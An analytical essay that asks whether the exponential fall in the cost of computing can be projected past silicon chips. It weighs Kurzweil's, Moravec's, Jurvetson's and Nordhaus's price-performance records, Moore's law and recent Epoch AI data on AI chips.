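# Whether exponential growth in computing can be projected from one hardware technology to the next, from census tabulators to molecular circuits

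## Computing machines since 1890 and how their progress is measured

The price of computation has fallen for more than a century, while the hardware has changed completely several times. Clerks at the 1890 US census counted the population with tabulators that used electromagnets and dials. Engineers later built computers from telephone relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and, since the 1960s, integrated circuits, which carry many transistors on one piece of silicon. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) that computer performance had improved on calculation by hand by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard of comparison.

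Integrated circuits improved in large part because manufacturers kept making transistors smaller, but they cannot do so forever, because a transistor needs at least a few atoms. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that growth will continue past that limit, because it is a property of computing as a whole and passes from each technology to its successor. If the growth of recent decades instead came from something particular to silicon, the next device may bring slower growth or none, and plans that assume computing will become a thousand times cheaper would be far off.

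### Five ways to switch a current

A digital machine needs parts that a signal can switch between two states. The five technologies in Kurzweil's account differ mainly in the kind of switch they use.

Herman Hollerith, who had worked on the 1880 census, described his electric census tabulator in *An Electric Tabulating System* in 1889. A clerk punched a card for each person and laid it in a press, which pushed spring-loaded pins against the card. Wherever there was a hole, a pin passed through into a small cup of mercury and closed a circuit. The current energised an electromagnet, which pulled a metal arm and advanced a dial by one. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine*, the 1890 machines had 40 of these dials, and an experienced clerk could process 80 cards a minute. The machines could only count, not multiply.

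A relay also has an electromagnet, but the arm it pulls opens or closes another electrical contact. One circuit can therefore control another, and a designer can wire a chain of them to carry out logic and arithmetic. Hollerith already used small relays inside his tabulator to count combinations such as native white males, so the boundary with the previous technology is blurred. A purer example is George Stibitz's Complex Number Calculator at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which was completed in 1939, according to the Computer History Museum's *Timeline of Computer History*. It contained 450 telephone relays and could multiply and divide eight-digit numbers, according to the museum's *Bell Labs Model I Relay Calculator (Complex Number Calculator)*.

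Vacuum tubes did away with moving parts. Inside an evacuated glass bulb, a hot electrode gives off electrons, which fly towards a positively charged plate. A negative voltage on a wire grid between them holds the electrons back. Because only electrons move, a tube switches in microseconds, while a relay takes milliseconds. The ENIAC of 1946, which Nordhaus lists as the first electronic automatic computer, used vacuum tubes.

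The transistor gives the same control inside a solid, without a vacuum or a hot electrode. A small electrical signal at one terminal controls the current between two others. Physicists invented the transistor in 1947, and it entered computers between 1953 and 1956. The IBM 7094 of the early 1960s is a typical transistor machine. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil recalled sharing one as a student at MIT, where it took up half a building.

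An integrated circuit uses the same kind of switch as earlier transistor computers, but its transistors and the wiring between them are manufactured together on a single chip. The first microprocessor, a chip that holds a whole processor, appeared in 1971 with 2,300 transistors.

Nordhaus sorted the same history into seven stages rather than five, beginning with manual arithmetic and purely mechanical calculators. The machines in his data overlap in time, with relays from 1939 to 1944, vacuum tubes from 1942 to 1961, transistors from 1956 to 1979, and microprocessors from 1971. The number of technology changes therefore depends somewhat on who sorts the history, which matters for an argument that counts past changes as evidence for the next one.

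### What a dollar buys

Computers built from different parts can be compared by price-performance, the number of computations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. Kurzweil plotted it for 49 machines, as instructions per second per thousand constant dollars. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) applies the same idea to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most AI systems. Nordhaus used the inverse, the price of a unit of computing power, so his curve falls as price-performance improves. He also included operating costs in addition to the cost of the machine.

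Performance and price-performance can grow at quite different rates. The research group Epoch AI compared two Nvidia chips, the P100 from 2016 and the recent GB300. The GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance but costs about 5.5 times as much after adjusting for inflation, so performance per dollar increased about 37-fold.

Prices also include profit margins, so a price war could raise measured price-performance without any improvement in the chips. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second (operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number), while a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e chip bought 3.6 trillion. Some of the gap is Nvidia's margin, because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia.

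### Exponential growth, double exponential growth and the S-curve

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, then stays constant. For a yearly growth rate *g* the doubling time in years is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. Putting 0.49 into the formula gives a doubling time of 1.7 years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, and thirty by about a billion.

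An ordinary graph is of little use for such growth, because the last few points dwarf all the others. Researchers therefore plot the logarithm of the quantity, which turns equal multiplications into equal steps up the page. Under exponential growth,

log P(t) = log P(0) + (t / T) × log 2,

which is the equation of a straight line. The shorter the doubling time, the steeper the line.

In double exponential growth, the growth rate grows exponentially, so doubling times keep shrinking. The table shows two invented series that both start at one computation per second per dollar. The first multiplies by ten every decade. The second multiplies by ten in the first decade, by a hundred in the second, by ten thousand in the third and by a hundred million in the fourth, so the number of tenfold steps doubles each decade.

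| Decades elapsed | Exponential series | Its logarithm | Double exponential series | Its logarithm | Average doubling time of the second series in that decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 3.0 years |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 1,000 | 3 | 1.5 years |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 | 10 million | 7 | 0.75 years |
| 4 | 10,000 | 4 | 1,000 trillion | 15 | 0.38 years |

The logarithms of the first series are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which form a straight line when plotted, while those of the second are 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, which curve upward. Kurzweil reported a similar but gentler curve for his 49 machines.

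A series that bends upward on a logarithmic graph may be a double exponential, or it may have grown at one steady rate until some year and at a faster steady rate afterwards. Economists call the date of such a change a trend break. The two shapes can be hard to tell apart with data from only a few dozen scattered machines, but they lead to very different forecasts. After a trend break, growth may continue at the new rate, while a double exponential has to keep accelerating.

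An S-curve starts slowly, grows fast and then levels off at a ceiling. Kurzweil held that each single technology follows one, Moore's law included, and that only the succession of technologies is exponential. The early part of an S-curve closely resembles exponential growth. Take a standard S-curve that starts at 1, at first doubles about every year, and has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years it reaches 31, compared with 32 for an exponential with no ceiling. After ten years it reaches about 506, compared with 1,024, and after fifteen about 970, compared with 32,768. Someone measuring in year five, with ordinary errors in the data, could not tell which curve the growth was following.

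Short records also mislead in other ways. Epoch AI's annual growth rate of 49 percent is an average over twelve quarters. Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of between 1.4 and 2.3 years.

### Moore's law and what it counts

The best-known exponential in computing is the growth in the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest. Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, described it in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more parts, but past a certain point so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cheapest number was about 50, and it had been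 doubling roughly every year. Moore expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. He based this projection on a line through only five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Ten years later, Moore (1975) broke this growth into its sources in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since the first planar transistor of 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, which together made about 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", mostly wasting less of the chip's surface on areas that held no components. Little of that waste was left to remove, so Moore expected cleverness to contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore forecast that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end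 of the decade. "Moore's law" now usually refers to this revised rate, applied to the number of transistors on a chip.

The two-year doubling of transistor counts held up well. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* compares the 2,300 transistors on the 1971 chip with the 42 million on Intel's Pentium 4 in 2000, an increase of about 14 doublings in 29 years. The paper gives the growth as a logarithmic rate of 34 percent a year, which equals about 40 percent with ordinary compounding and is consistent with a two-year doubling. Nordhaus also uses logarithmic rates, under which a quantity that doubles every year grows by 69.3 percent a year.

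A transistor count does not measure computation per dollar. It omits the chip's price, the speed at which the transistors switch, and design techniques such as starting one instruction before the last has finished or keeping frequently used data in fast memory near the processor. Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that each doubling in the number of transistors came with a doubling of speed, and so with four times the computing power. Moore's 1965 article did consider cost, but per component rather than per computation. For these reasons Kurzweil preferred to measure speed per unit cost, which also suits his argument because it can be applied to machines built before chips existed. Transistor counts could therefore stall while price-performance kept rising through better design or cheaper manufacture, or keep doubling while a dollar bought little more computing than before, if chips became more expensive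 or the extra transistors did little useful work.

### Cheaper computing and more computing

The total amount of computing in the world is a third quantity, often confused with these two. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a worldwide total, as of January 2026, equal to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This is much faster than the 1.7-year doubling time for price-performance, mainly because buyers are spending more.

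Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures suggest that the computing power sold per quarter rose roughly 40-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, mostly because buyers spent more. Quarterly spending on the chips in the data rose some 16-fold, from about $3.8 billion to about $60 billion in 2025 dollars, while the computing power that an average dollar bought rose about 2.5 times.

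A company can double its computing capacity by buying twice as many chips of the same model, without any change in price-performance. The growth of giant data centres is therefore poor evidence that the trend Kurzweil described continues. It affects that trend only indirectly, to the extent that the extra money pays for research and factories that make the next chips better value.

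## The argument that growth continues from one technology to the next

Kurzweil's forecast for computing after silicon depends on six premises. The argument below is the strongest version that he and others with similar views have given.

1. Every calculating machine since 1890 has a speed and a price, so price-performance puts them all on one scale.
2. On that scale, price-performance has grown at least exponentially for more than a century, through two world wars and the Great Depression.
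3. Each computing paradigm follows an S-curve. Whenever one levelled off, another was ready to take over, so the total kept growing.
4. The growth comes from a feedback, in which engineers use today's computers to design better ones. The feedback does not depend on any particular device, so it outlasts each of them.
5. Laboratories already have candidates to succeed the flat silicon chip, above all circuits that fill a volume.
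6. The limits that physics sets on computing are too far away to matter this century.

Therefore price-performance will go on growing exponentially, or faster, after flat silicon chips stop improving.

The historical record alone would make a weak case, because five technologies give only four transitions, and four successes could be luck. The feedback in premise 4 gives a reason to expect the fifth transition to succeed too. But feedback cannot guarantee that a better device exists, so the argument also needs a candidate technology and some physical room for improvement. The argument depends much less on growth being faster than exponential, because exponential growth would still support the conclusion, though with slower growth in the future.

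### Kurzweil's 2001 essay

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil reported that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001. The curve he fitted to the twentieth century rises from 0.00001 calculations per second per $1,000 in 1900 to about 2.5 billion in 2000, which is nearly 48 doublings. For 2000 and later he assumed a different kind of calculation, the simple one that a neural network performs at each connection, so his projection is not quite on the same scale as his historical record. He estimated that these simpler calculations cost at most a hundredth as much as ordinary ones, a difference equal to about six years of growth at the 2001 rate.

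Moore's law covers only the fifth paradigm in this history, the integrated circuit. Kurzweil expected the law to end by 2019 at the latest, when the features of a transistor would be a few atoms wide. He expected the next change to resemble the end of the vacuum tube. In *The Singularity*, he recalled that engineers kept shrinking tubes until they could make them no smaller and still keep the vacuum, and then turned to a different device, the transistor. In another talk, published by the online magazine Edge, he added that transistors already had a market by then in radios and other small niches.

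He also argued that successors should arrive on time because the pressure to develop the next technology grows as people see the current one nearing its end. This would make the timing of past changes less of a coincidence. But pressure can only increase research effort, and whether that effort produces a cheaper computer depends on what the candidate technologies can do.

Kurzweil based his argument for the sixth paradigm on the brain. By his estimate, each connection between neurons performs only about 200 calculations per second, some ten million times slower than the electronics of 2001. The brain makes up for this with about 100 trillion connections that work in parallel and are arranged in three dimensions. Chips are flat, so building in three dimensions would make room for much more circuitry. Nanotubes were his main example, but he also listed three-dimensional silicon chips and optical,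 crystalline, DNA and quantum computing. In the talk at Edge he went further and claimed a "universal belief" that three-dimensional molecular computing was feasible and would arrive before Moore's law ran out. The brain does show that a dense mass of slow parts can compute a lot, but it gives little indication of the price of a manufactured equivalent, which price-performance also depends on.

Kurzweil anticipated the objection that exponential growth always ends when resources run out. The usual example is a species in a new habitat, such as rabbits in Australia, which multiplies exponentially until food and space run short. He replied that technological progress draws on different resources. Each generation of tools helps build the next, as when engineers use computers to design new ones, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new things to try. He accepted that matter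 and energy eventually set a limit, but thought it was up to a couple of centuries away.

This is a good reply for ideas, because engineers don't use up an idea by using it. But money, like the rabbits' food, is limited. In Kurzweil's model, growth is faster than exponential only because spending on computing also grows exponentially, and that spending cannot grow faster than the economy forever.

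### Moravec's machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec had already made a narrower version of the case in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He tabulated the price of a transistor, which fell from $100 in 1951 to $1 in 1960, 8 cents on an integrated circuit in 1965 and a twentieth of a cent in 1976. Allowing for gains in speed and reliability, he found that the price of a switch had fallen tenfold every five years, or by half about every eighteen months. He saw no danger of a slowdown, and named superconducting switches as a possible successor. He also described a new memory chip with folded, thicker cells as a first step towards building in three dimensions.

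Moravec's work already contains much of the later argument, although his curve started in 1950 and covered only transistors. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil dated his own first charts to about 1984 and said that no one knew of the trend at the time, but Moravec's price table is older than those charts.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) later extended the record back to 1900 by plotting the computing power per $1,000 of 150 machines up to 1997. Mechanical and electromechanical calculators had become a thousand times faster than hand calculation by 1940, and the computing available at a given cost then rose a millionfold by 1980. Computing power per dollar doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.

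His explanation, miniaturisation, was more specific than Kurzweil's. Smaller parts have less inertia, so they switch faster and use less energy, and more of them fit into a given space. First the moving part shrank, from gears to electrical contacts to bunches of electrons. Then the structure around it shrank, from thumb-sized tubes to fly-sized transistors to specks on a chip. If miniaturisation explains the whole century, it explains why growth continued through so many changes of device, but it also implies that this kind of growth will end once parts reach the size of atoms. Further growth would then have to come from something else, such as stacking parts in three dimensions.

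Moravec's best evidence against pessimists came from the mid-1970s. The finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, barely more than the wavelength of the light that manufacturers used to draw them. Experienced engineers warned in print that progress would soon end. They expected random variation in the number of impurity atoms to ruin most components, and worried about heat, interference between wires and memory cells that lost their contents to radiation. Manufacturers overcame these problems with shorter wavelengths, lower voltages, better insulators and other changes, and progress sped up. Moravec observed that many of the solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, barely noticed by the engineers who were perfecting the established processes.

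Moravec expected the same to happen after a second wave of worried articles in 1996. The recovery from the crisis of the 1970s is a fair reason to distrust predictions that chips are about to stop improving. But the technology that survived that crisis was the integrated circuit, so the episode is evidence that one technology can last longer than experts expect, not that a new one takes over when the old one stalls. Moravec's own forecast did not depend on such a change either. He thought existing techniques would last another decade, with components that exploit quantum interference gradually joining them on the chip, and that molecular and quantum computers would matter "sooner or later".

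Moravec's and Kurzweil's charts agree partly because they share data. The sources for Kurzweil's 2005 version, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, include both Moravec's file of machines and his book *Mind Children* (1988). The similarity of the two curves is therefore weak evidence for either. Separately collected prices would provide a better check. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* describes such a check by Sandberg and Bostrom, whose data do not appear to come directly from Moravec. Sandberg and Bostrom found a tenfold improvement every 5.6 years, or a doubling about every 20 months.

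### Jurvetson's updates

The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson (2004), in *Transcending Moore's Law with Molecular Electronics and Nanotechnology*, reused Kurzweil's chart and added the cheapest PC on Walmart's website to check that the curve had not flattened. He wrote that computing had jumped to a new kind of hardware five times and would need to do so again. But five kinds of hardware have only four jumps between them, and Kurzweil counted "at least four".

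Jurvetson emphasized premise 2. Neither the Great Depression nor the world wars caused a meaningful delay on the chart, he argued, so the trend must be largely independent of the economy. The chart is too coarse to support this. Each gridline marks a hundredfold improvement over the one below. With a doubling time of three years, a complete five-year halt would leave later machines only about a factor of three below the trend, a quarter of the distance between two gridlines. The machines of the 1930s are too few and too scattered for anyone to notice a gap of that size.

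Jurvetson called molecular electronics the main contender to replace silicon, and his firm had invested in several companies in the field. One of them, Nantero, was developing memory chips from carbon nanotubes.

Jurvetson has since extended the chart in *Moore's Law over 120 Years* (2016), *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) and *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024). In the recent points, Nvidia's graphics chips replace ordinary processors and are then replaced by chips designed specifically for neural networks. He plots only the best machine of its day and leaves out thousands of others, including everything Intel has made in the past 15 years. This is a reasonable way to track the best hardware, but it can hide a slowdown that affects most buyers.

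All these recent leaders are silicon integrated circuits, so they are not further examples of a change from one device to another. They do suggest that redesigning chips for a particular kind of work can keep price-performance rising for some time without a new paradigm. The 2024 chart covers a 10^21-fold improvement, but its highest point is a prediction for a Mythic chip in 2026. Jurvetson said in 2023 that he had invested in Mythic's analogue technology.

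*The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* recommends another 20 years of the trend as the best assumption for business planning. Kurzweil went further and expected no physical obstacle to it for the rest of the century.

### What changed in Kurzweil's 2024 book

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the central claim that computing becomes exponentially cheaper because each advance makes it easier to design the next, and that this will continue after transistors reach their physical limits. But the evidence has changed in two ways.

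The main chart now runs from 1939 to 2023. According to a note, it covers only the era of programmable computers so that the machines are easier to compare, and approximate figures for earlier electromechanical devices extend the trend back to at least the 1880s. The later start makes premise 1 easier to defend, because nobody has to decide how many computations a census tabulator performed. But a chart that starts with the relay machines of 1939 can show only three changes of device: to tubes, to transistors and to integrated circuits.

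Growth is also slower than the 2001 essay implied. Kurzweil describes the new chart as a roughly straight line, meaning plain exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 16 months. This fits his statement that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had 18 years earlier, in 2005. If price-performance had doubled every year over that period, as it supposedly was doing in 2001, the factor would have been about 260,000. The table compares the growth rates in the various accounts. Where an account gives only a total improvement, the doubling time is calculated from it.

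| Account | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 1900–1940 | about 4 years |
| | 1940–1980 | about 2 years |
| | 1980s | 18 months |
| | late 1990s | 12 months |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 1910–1950 | 3 years |
| | 1950–1966 | 2 years |
| | around 2001 | 1 year |
| Jurvetson, 2004 | about 1974–2004 | 1 year |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | 1969–2016 | 18 months |
| | 2005 to about 2023 | 16 months |

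The rows for 1974–2004 and 1969–2016 cover many of the same years, but their doubling times differ by half a year. Over three decades, that difference amounts to ten doublings, or a factor of a thousand. The choice of machines may explain some of the gap, but the gap is far too large to ignore when judging whether growth has been speeding up.

Some defenders still hold to the older, steeper curve. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* argues against analyses that find a doubling time of two to three years. It adds one graphics chip from 2023, AMD's RX 7600, to Kurzweil's original plot and concludes that the trend has continued essentially unabated. A single chip near the line suggests that the overall level is about right, but it does not show how fast growth has been in recent years. On a chart that spans a century, the points would stay close to the line for many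 years even after a marked slowdown.

### Three forecasts that need different evidence

Writers often treat three forecasts as one: that some technology will succeed the flat silicon chip, that it will do so without a pause in growth, and that it will consist of three-dimensional nanotube circuits. One of these forecasts can come true while another fails.

To support the claim that some successor to silicon will come, researchers would need a device that can do a whole computing task and has a believable route to beating the best silicon chips per dollar. A single fast switch in a laboratory is not enough, since the price of a computer depends on making billions of switches that work together. The device must also have enough physical room for improvement to justify the cost of replacing silicon. Moravec and Kurzweil list many candidates, which strengthens the claim because only one has to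 succeed, but the candidates' chances are not independent because they share some obstacles. One is heat. Jurvetson noted in 2004 that silicon transistors stacked into a volume would melt. Another is the cost of factories. He put the cost of a chip plant at $3 billion and said it was doubling every three years, a rate that would bring it to about $3 trillion after thirty years.

This forecast has no date, so a long delay would not refute it. It is therefore easier to believe than the others, but less useful for planning.

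The claim that growth will continue without a pause needs evidence about timing. Transistors were sold in other products before they took over computing. Moravec's table lists a transistor hearing aid in 1952 and transistor radios in 1955. If the next change is to go as smoothly, silicon's successor should be on sale in some niche well before progress in silicon stalls, and its cost per computation should be falling faster than silicon's.

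If price-performance doubles every 16 months, a ten-year pause in improvement would leave it about 180 times below the trend, even if an excellent successor to silicon then appeared. However, growth could continue for a while without a successor if designers keep finding better ways to use silicon.

**The successor will be nanotubes in three dimensions.** This forecast predicts both a material and a shape, and either could arrive without the other. Stacked silicon chips, which Kurzweil included among his alternatives, would use the third dimension without nanotubes, and nanotube transistors could go onto a flat chip. Jurvetson expected molecular switches to begin in much this way, replacing the transistors on an otherwise standard silicon chip, and to spread into the third dimension only later. Evidence for the full forecast would have to show that manufacturers can place and wire enormous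 numbers of nanotubes in many layers, remove the heat, and sell the result for less per computation than the best silicon.

In his 2024 introduction, Kurzweil refers only to "new technologies" after the transistor, which is a much weaker claim than the nanotube forecast. Some other device might continue the trend even if nanotubes fail. But the forecast of unbroken growth could be wrong even if nanotubes eventually succeed, for example if silicon stalled in 2030 and nanotube processors did not go on sale until 2045.

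## Whether a census tabulator and a modern chip can share one scale

The premise that every calculating machine since 1890 fits on one scale is hardest to defend for the oldest machine, Hollerith's tabulator. Nordhaus reports that it processed 10,491 cards in five and a half hours in an 1889 government test, or about 32 cards a minute. That is only 40 percent of the 80 cards a minute that the Census Bureau gives for an experienced clerk, so even the machine's speed may have depended on who fed it.

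It is also unclear what the machine did 0.53 times a second. One card could advance several dials at once. If each card advanced a single dial, the tabulator performed about half an addition a second, always of the number one. If each card had advanced all 40 dials, the rate would have been 21 additions a second.

*The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), an early draft of the same study, instead treats each card as one long number. A card had 288 places for a hole, so Nordhaus gave the tabulator a word length (the number of bits it handles at once) of 288 bits and counted each card as one addition. He then estimated how long the tabulator would have taken to multiply by repeated addition. On these assumptions, the tabulator was about ten times as powerful as a clerk with a pencil.

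This figure is a conversion rather than a measurement, because nobody ever multiplied on a census tabulator. The machine counted people by category far faster than any other method of its day but was useless for adding up a ledger, so a factor of ten doesn't describe its performance at either job.

### How Nordhaus built his index

Nordhaus measured computer power relative to calculation by hand. A person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has one unit.

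He rated the early adding machines by how quickly they added numbers of a fixed length. One of his sources is a 1909 report by the manufacturer Burroughs, in which a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine.

Addition alone is a poor test of machines that also multiply and store numbers. To connect the two kinds, Nordhaus used a formula from Moravec, in which computer power is proportional to

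[6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8].

The numerator estimates how much information one operation delivers, in bits. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. Memory enters the numerator as a logarithm, so doubling it adds only one bit.

For computers from the 1940s to the early 1970s, Nordhaus also drew on a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation. The 2002 draft summarises it as

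power ≈ 10⁶ × √[(word length − 7) × memory / (calculation time + input-output time)].

Knight based his mix of operations on 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs run on IBM computers. His data appear to be lost, according to Nordhaus. Knight's two articles in the trade magazine Datamation remain the standard references for the period, although Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) suspects that very few people who cite them have read them.

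For recent machines, Nordhaus used benchmarks, which time a computer on a fixed set of programs. The SPEC2000 benchmark includes file compression, chess and a particle physics simulation.

The last step is to chain these scales together. When the same machines are rated on two scales, the ratio between their ratings converts one scale into the other. In the draft, for example, Nordhaus multiplied Knight's ratings by 22.74, the average ratio after he left out outliers. Where a machine had ratings from both formulas, he often took their geometric mean. On the finished index, the VAX 11/780, the reference minicomputer for many later tests, is about 150 million times as powerful as a person with a pencil.

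Small errors at each link could add up, so Nordhaus checked the whole chain with a direct test. A colleague timed a 1.7 GHz Dell PC, which took 60 seconds to do 100 billion multiplications and 315 seconds to do a trillion additions. Using Moravec's formula, these times gave a rating of 470 billion times manual calculation, compared with 410 billion from the chained index. The two figures agree very well over eleven orders of magnitude, but the test covers only arithmetic, the one kind of work that every machine on the scale could do in some form.

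### Hardware price and the full cost of a computation

The index also requires an hourly cost for each machine. Nordhaus counted 10 percent of the machine's price a year for interest and another 10 percent for depreciation, and assumed 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 machine therefore costs $200 a year, or ten cents an hour. He then added operating costs, including the wages of the people who ran the machine.

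Wages greatly affect how the early machines compare. In the 2002 draft, the equipment for hand calculation costs a dollar and the tabulator more than $80,000, in 1996 prices. Per dollar of hardware, hand calculation outperforms the tabulator by a factor of about 8,600. When wages are included, a computation on the tabulator costs half as much as one by hand. Price-performance counts only the hardware, so it gives absurd results for any device that needs a person for every step.

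The distortion works against Kurzweil's case, because counting only hardware understates how far the cost of computing fell. The Victor Model 110, a 1919 adding machine, cost $100, and hardware made up about 2 percent of the cost of using it. From this machine to a 2002 Dell PC, the hardware cost of a computation fell about 12 billion-fold, while the full cost fell about 200 billion-fold.

Nordhaus's uniform assumptions are less harmful. A PC probably loses far more than the assumed 10 percent of its value each year, because better ones keep appearing. With 40 percent depreciation, its capital cost would be two and a half times as high. But a server that runs day and night is in use for more than four times the assumed 2,000 hours a year, which lowers its capital cost per hour.

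### Tasks that change along the way

Between 1850 and 2006, the tasks used to build the index changed from adding figures to running large programs. Nordhaus argues that this change makes the index understate progress. If he prices only addition, the oldest task, the result is nearly the same, because computer power has grown at almost the same pace as the speed of addition. But early machines could not have done a modern task at all, so the fall in its cost is too large for any index to measure. A benchmark includes only tasks that are practical when it is designed, so each new one leaves out this gain.

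The case for one scale is convincing for the century as a whole but less so for shorter periods. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar rose by 52 percent a year on WorldBench, a test based on ordinary PC software, and by 62 percent on Nordhaus's index, both as logarithmic rates. Over ten years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 2.7. None of the benchmarks Nordhaus examined weights its tasks by their economic importance, so he could not say which rate was more accurate.

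Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* points out that the index also ignores storage, input and output, which make up most of the cost of some systems. Economists can instead use a hedonic price index, which estimates what buyers pay for each feature and adjusts for quality accordingly. One such index, by R. J. Gordon, shows the price of mainframes falling 922-fold between 1951 and 1983. In Nordhaus's draft, the cost of a computation, unadjusted for inflation, fell about 1,300-fold from the Univac I of 1951 to the VAX 750 of 1983, and about 7,000-fold from the Univac to the IBM PC/XT, also of 1983. Here, the choice between two computers from the same year affected the result more than the choice of method.

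### Weak data before 1945

Nordhaus's data include 32 technologies from before 1940, and he considers the figures for only 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates of a single machine's performance can differ by a factor of three. He regards all the pre-1945 figures as "subject to large errors".

The notes to the 2002 draft show how uncertain some prices are. One historian put the cost of the Harvard Mark I at $200,000 and another at $500,000. For the Zuse Z1 of 1938, the only figure was the cost of rebuilding it in 1989. The EDSAC of 1949, also one of Kurzweil's 49 machines, cost between £2,500 and a million dollars. Nordhaus used Moravec's figure of $100,000 for the EDSAC because he had no better estimate.

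Some of the ratings in the draft come directly from Moravec and fit badly with those Nordhaus worked out himself. The Monroe calculator of 1911 is rated slower than a clerk with a pencil. An IBM tabulator of 1919 is rated only 12 percent faster than the clerk, although the 1890 tabulator is rated about ten times faster. By these ratings, tabulators became eight times slower in 29 years while their price rose from $5,000 to $20,000. The two men probably rated them differently.

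The Monroe and the 1919 tabulator are among the first five machines on Kurzweil's list, and his 2005 chart draws on Moravec's data. If Moravec rated the early machines too low, growth since then looks faster than it was.

### Which machines to plot

The first of Kurzweil's 49 machines is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a programmable mechanical computer that nobody finished. Kurzweil dates it to 1900. According to a chart of computing history from Trinity College Dublin, Babbage conceived the engine in 1834 and had built part of it by 1871. A timeline credited to Kurzweil Technologies dates its principle to 1832. An unfinished machine has no measured speed or selling price, so Kurzweil's figures for both must be guesses. If he had kept those guesses but used the date of the design, the record would start more than 60 years earlier but show no more growth.

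The 1890 census tabulator, with which the story usually begins, is not on the list at all. Kurzweil's first Hollerith machine dates from 1908.

Choosing among real machines can matter just as much. The IBM 1620 and the DEC PDP-1, both on Kurzweil's list, date from 1960. By the figures in Nordhaus's draft, the hardware cost of a computation was about 120 times as high on the IBM as on the DEC, and the full cost about 220 times as high. A factor of 120 is nearly seven doublings, or some 14 years of progress at a two-year doubling time. Plotting only one of the two machines would noticeably change the curve for that decade.

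The gap between good and bad machines later shrank. All the 1994 computers in the same draft are within a factor of four of each other. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, noticed the same narrowing among his 150 machines and thought competition had probably caused it by driving weak computers off the market more quickly. When weak machines disappear from a sample, its average rises faster than its best machines improve, which could explain part of the upward bend in a curve fitted through all the points.

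Plotting only record-holders avoids that problem, but the result then depends on which kind of record is used. Nordhaus calculates that a supercomputer IBM sold for $50 million in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of performance as a 2004 Dell PC. Plotting the fastest machines would therefore be a poor way to track price-performance.

A median tracks the typical machine, which can change in kind over time. In Nordhaus's data, the median computer of the 1980s was only twice as powerful as that of the 1970s, yet a computation on it cost about a twelfth as much, because small personal computers had entered the sample alongside the mainframes. A chart of cost would therefore show much faster progress in those years than a chart of speed.

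### Fewer bits per number

The meaning of "a computation" is still changing. AI chips can work with numbers of different bit lengths, and shorter ones are less precise but need less storage and processing. According to Epoch AI, AI developers have moved to lower precision over time, using new hardware designed for it.

The table shows a hypothetical chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and doubles its rate each time the length of the numbers is halved. Real chips may not follow this pattern exactly.

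| Bits per number | Operations per second | Operations multiplied by bits |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100 trillion | 3,200 trillion |
| 16 | 200 trillion | 3,200 trillion |
| 8 | 400 trillion | 3,200 trillion |
| 4 | 800 trillion | 3,200 trillion |

The same hardware at the same price has four ratings, and the highest is eight times the lowest. Comparing the 32-bit rating of an old chip with the 4-bit rating of a new one would therefore show three doublings even if the two chips were identical. Multiplying operations by bits, as Epoch AI does in its estimates of computing per dollar, removes this apparent gain in this example.

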